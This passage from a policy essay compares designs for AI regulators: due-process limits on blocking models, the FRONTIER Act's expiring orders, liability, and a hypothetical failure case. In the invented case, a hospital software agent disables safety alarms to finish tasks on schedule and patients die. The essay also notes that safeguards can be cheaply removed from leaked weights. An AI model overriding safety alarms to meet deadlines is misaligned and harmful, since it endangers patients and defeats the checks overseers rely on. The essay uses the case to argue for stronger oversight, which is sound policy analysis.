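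### The power to stop a model and how to limit it

A regulator with the power to block a model could also use it to punish a company for its politics. The administration's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 made this a practical concern. The Institute for Law & AI considers it a serious problem that the government used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

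Hashim thinks this experience explains Anthropic's draft, which sets a high bar for blocking a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). A court would decide every question afresh, without deferring to officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

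The FRONTIER Act uses a similar threshold but lets the government act first and defend its decision afterwards. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order that expires after 45 days, or a final one that expires after 90 unless renewed on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, though an administration might still claim a different reason for acting.

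This seems the better balance, because a dangerous model can do a lot of harm while a court studies the evidence, and an order that expires limits the damage from a bad decision. But neither design deals well with an official who prefers to do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. Congress could also require the secretary to then act or publish reasons for not acting, much as Australia's bank supervisors must respond to a poor rating.

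Courts and state governments offer a second check if the federal regulator fails. Amodei now argues that federal law should mostly set a minimum for the states and should not weaken companies' existing liability, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ball's plan would trade away part of that liability. If a private body wrongly certified a model, people hurt by its misuse would then lose a way to challenge the company. Ball does have a fair point that lawsuits are an expensive remedy, since victims receive only about half of the money that American injury suits produce.

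### One failure under two designs

An invented case shows how these features might work together. A company builds an AI agent that maintains software for hospitals. In 400 internal tests on long tasks, the agent switches off a safety alarm nine times to finish on schedule. The company doesn't tell the regulator. The regulator runs 30 long tests of its own, sees nothing wrong and clears the model. If the fault appears in 9 of every 400 runs, there is about a 50 percent chance that it won't appear in 30 runs, since (1 − 9/400)³⁰ ≈ 0.5. Three months later the agent disables alarms at eleven hospitals, and 60 patients die.

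Under the weak design, the regulator depends on voluntary access and has no outside investigator. In the first week, the company withdraws the hospital product and blames how the hospitals installed it. The regulator replies that it ran the agreed tests, but its confidentiality agreement prevents it from publishing them. By month two, legislators are holding hearings, but nobody there knows about the 400 runs. In month four, the company releases a new model with the same fault. The regulator runs another 30 tests and again has an even chance of missing the problem.

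In month seven the government blocks that model under an unrelated law and gives no reasons. The company's supporters call this political revenge, and a rival's model with a similar fault stays on sale. A special inquiry opens in month ten, and much of its time goes to disputes over documents. In month fourteen an employee leaks the 400 results. Half the public now believes the regulator hid them, and the other half believes it was too incompetent to ask for them. By month eighteen the regulator has a new name and a new head, and several of its best testers have left.

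Under the strong design, the regulator makes the same mistake. It has a right to see the 400 results, but its staff are working to a deadline and don't ask for them. After the deaths, it issues a 45-day order that bars the model from unattended work in hospitals but allows other uses. The permanent investigator gets all the company's test records within three weeks. In month two, it publishes the main facts, including the regulator's failure to request the records, and puts the method for triggering the fault in a secret annex.

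In month three the regulator starts requiring companies to hand over every relevant test and runs 200 long tests of its own on each model. The chance of missing the same fault falls to about 1 percent. In month four the regulator finds the fault in the company's next model and in a rival's, and delays both models. The companies complain, and in month nine the president dismisses the regulator's chair. The new chair issues no more orders, but the levy still pays the testers, their results are still published, and a state attorney general sues the first company for failing to report the risk. In month twelve the outside reviewer warns that the regulator has stopped using its strongest power.

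At eighteen months, the strong regulator has done better on results, since it caught the next case of the fault it had missed. Its conduct was good at first and then weakened. Surveys might show that some trust has returned, but durability is in doubt and will depend on elections. The weak regulator has made no clear progress on any of the four measures. The example assumes that the investigator and the testers are competent, which no statute can guarantee.

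### Where the comparison with older regulators breaks down

AI moves much faster than the older industries. The regulator in the example needed three months to change its tests, which would be quick for a bank supervisor but might be too slow for AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the pace of Congress to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

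Setting up institutions before a failure saves some of the time needed to recover. Slowing the companies is another way to gain time. Amodei wants a legal waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor. He suggests 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Ninety days would be long enough for testers to find some faults, but not for a regulator to rebuild its reputation, because the public regains trust at its own pace, however fast the models improve.

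Some mistakes will also be harder to reverse. The FAA could ground aircraft quickly because it knew where they were. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once the company has published them or a thief has copied them. Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply. For those models, checks before release matter far more than the power to issue orders afterwards.

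Finally, every oversight body in the earlier cases failed in a country that still had courts, journalists and voters to demand reform. Some AI researchers fear failures so large that nobody could reform anything afterward. Even a regulator that can recover from its mistakes needs to get the first decision right to prevent failures like these.
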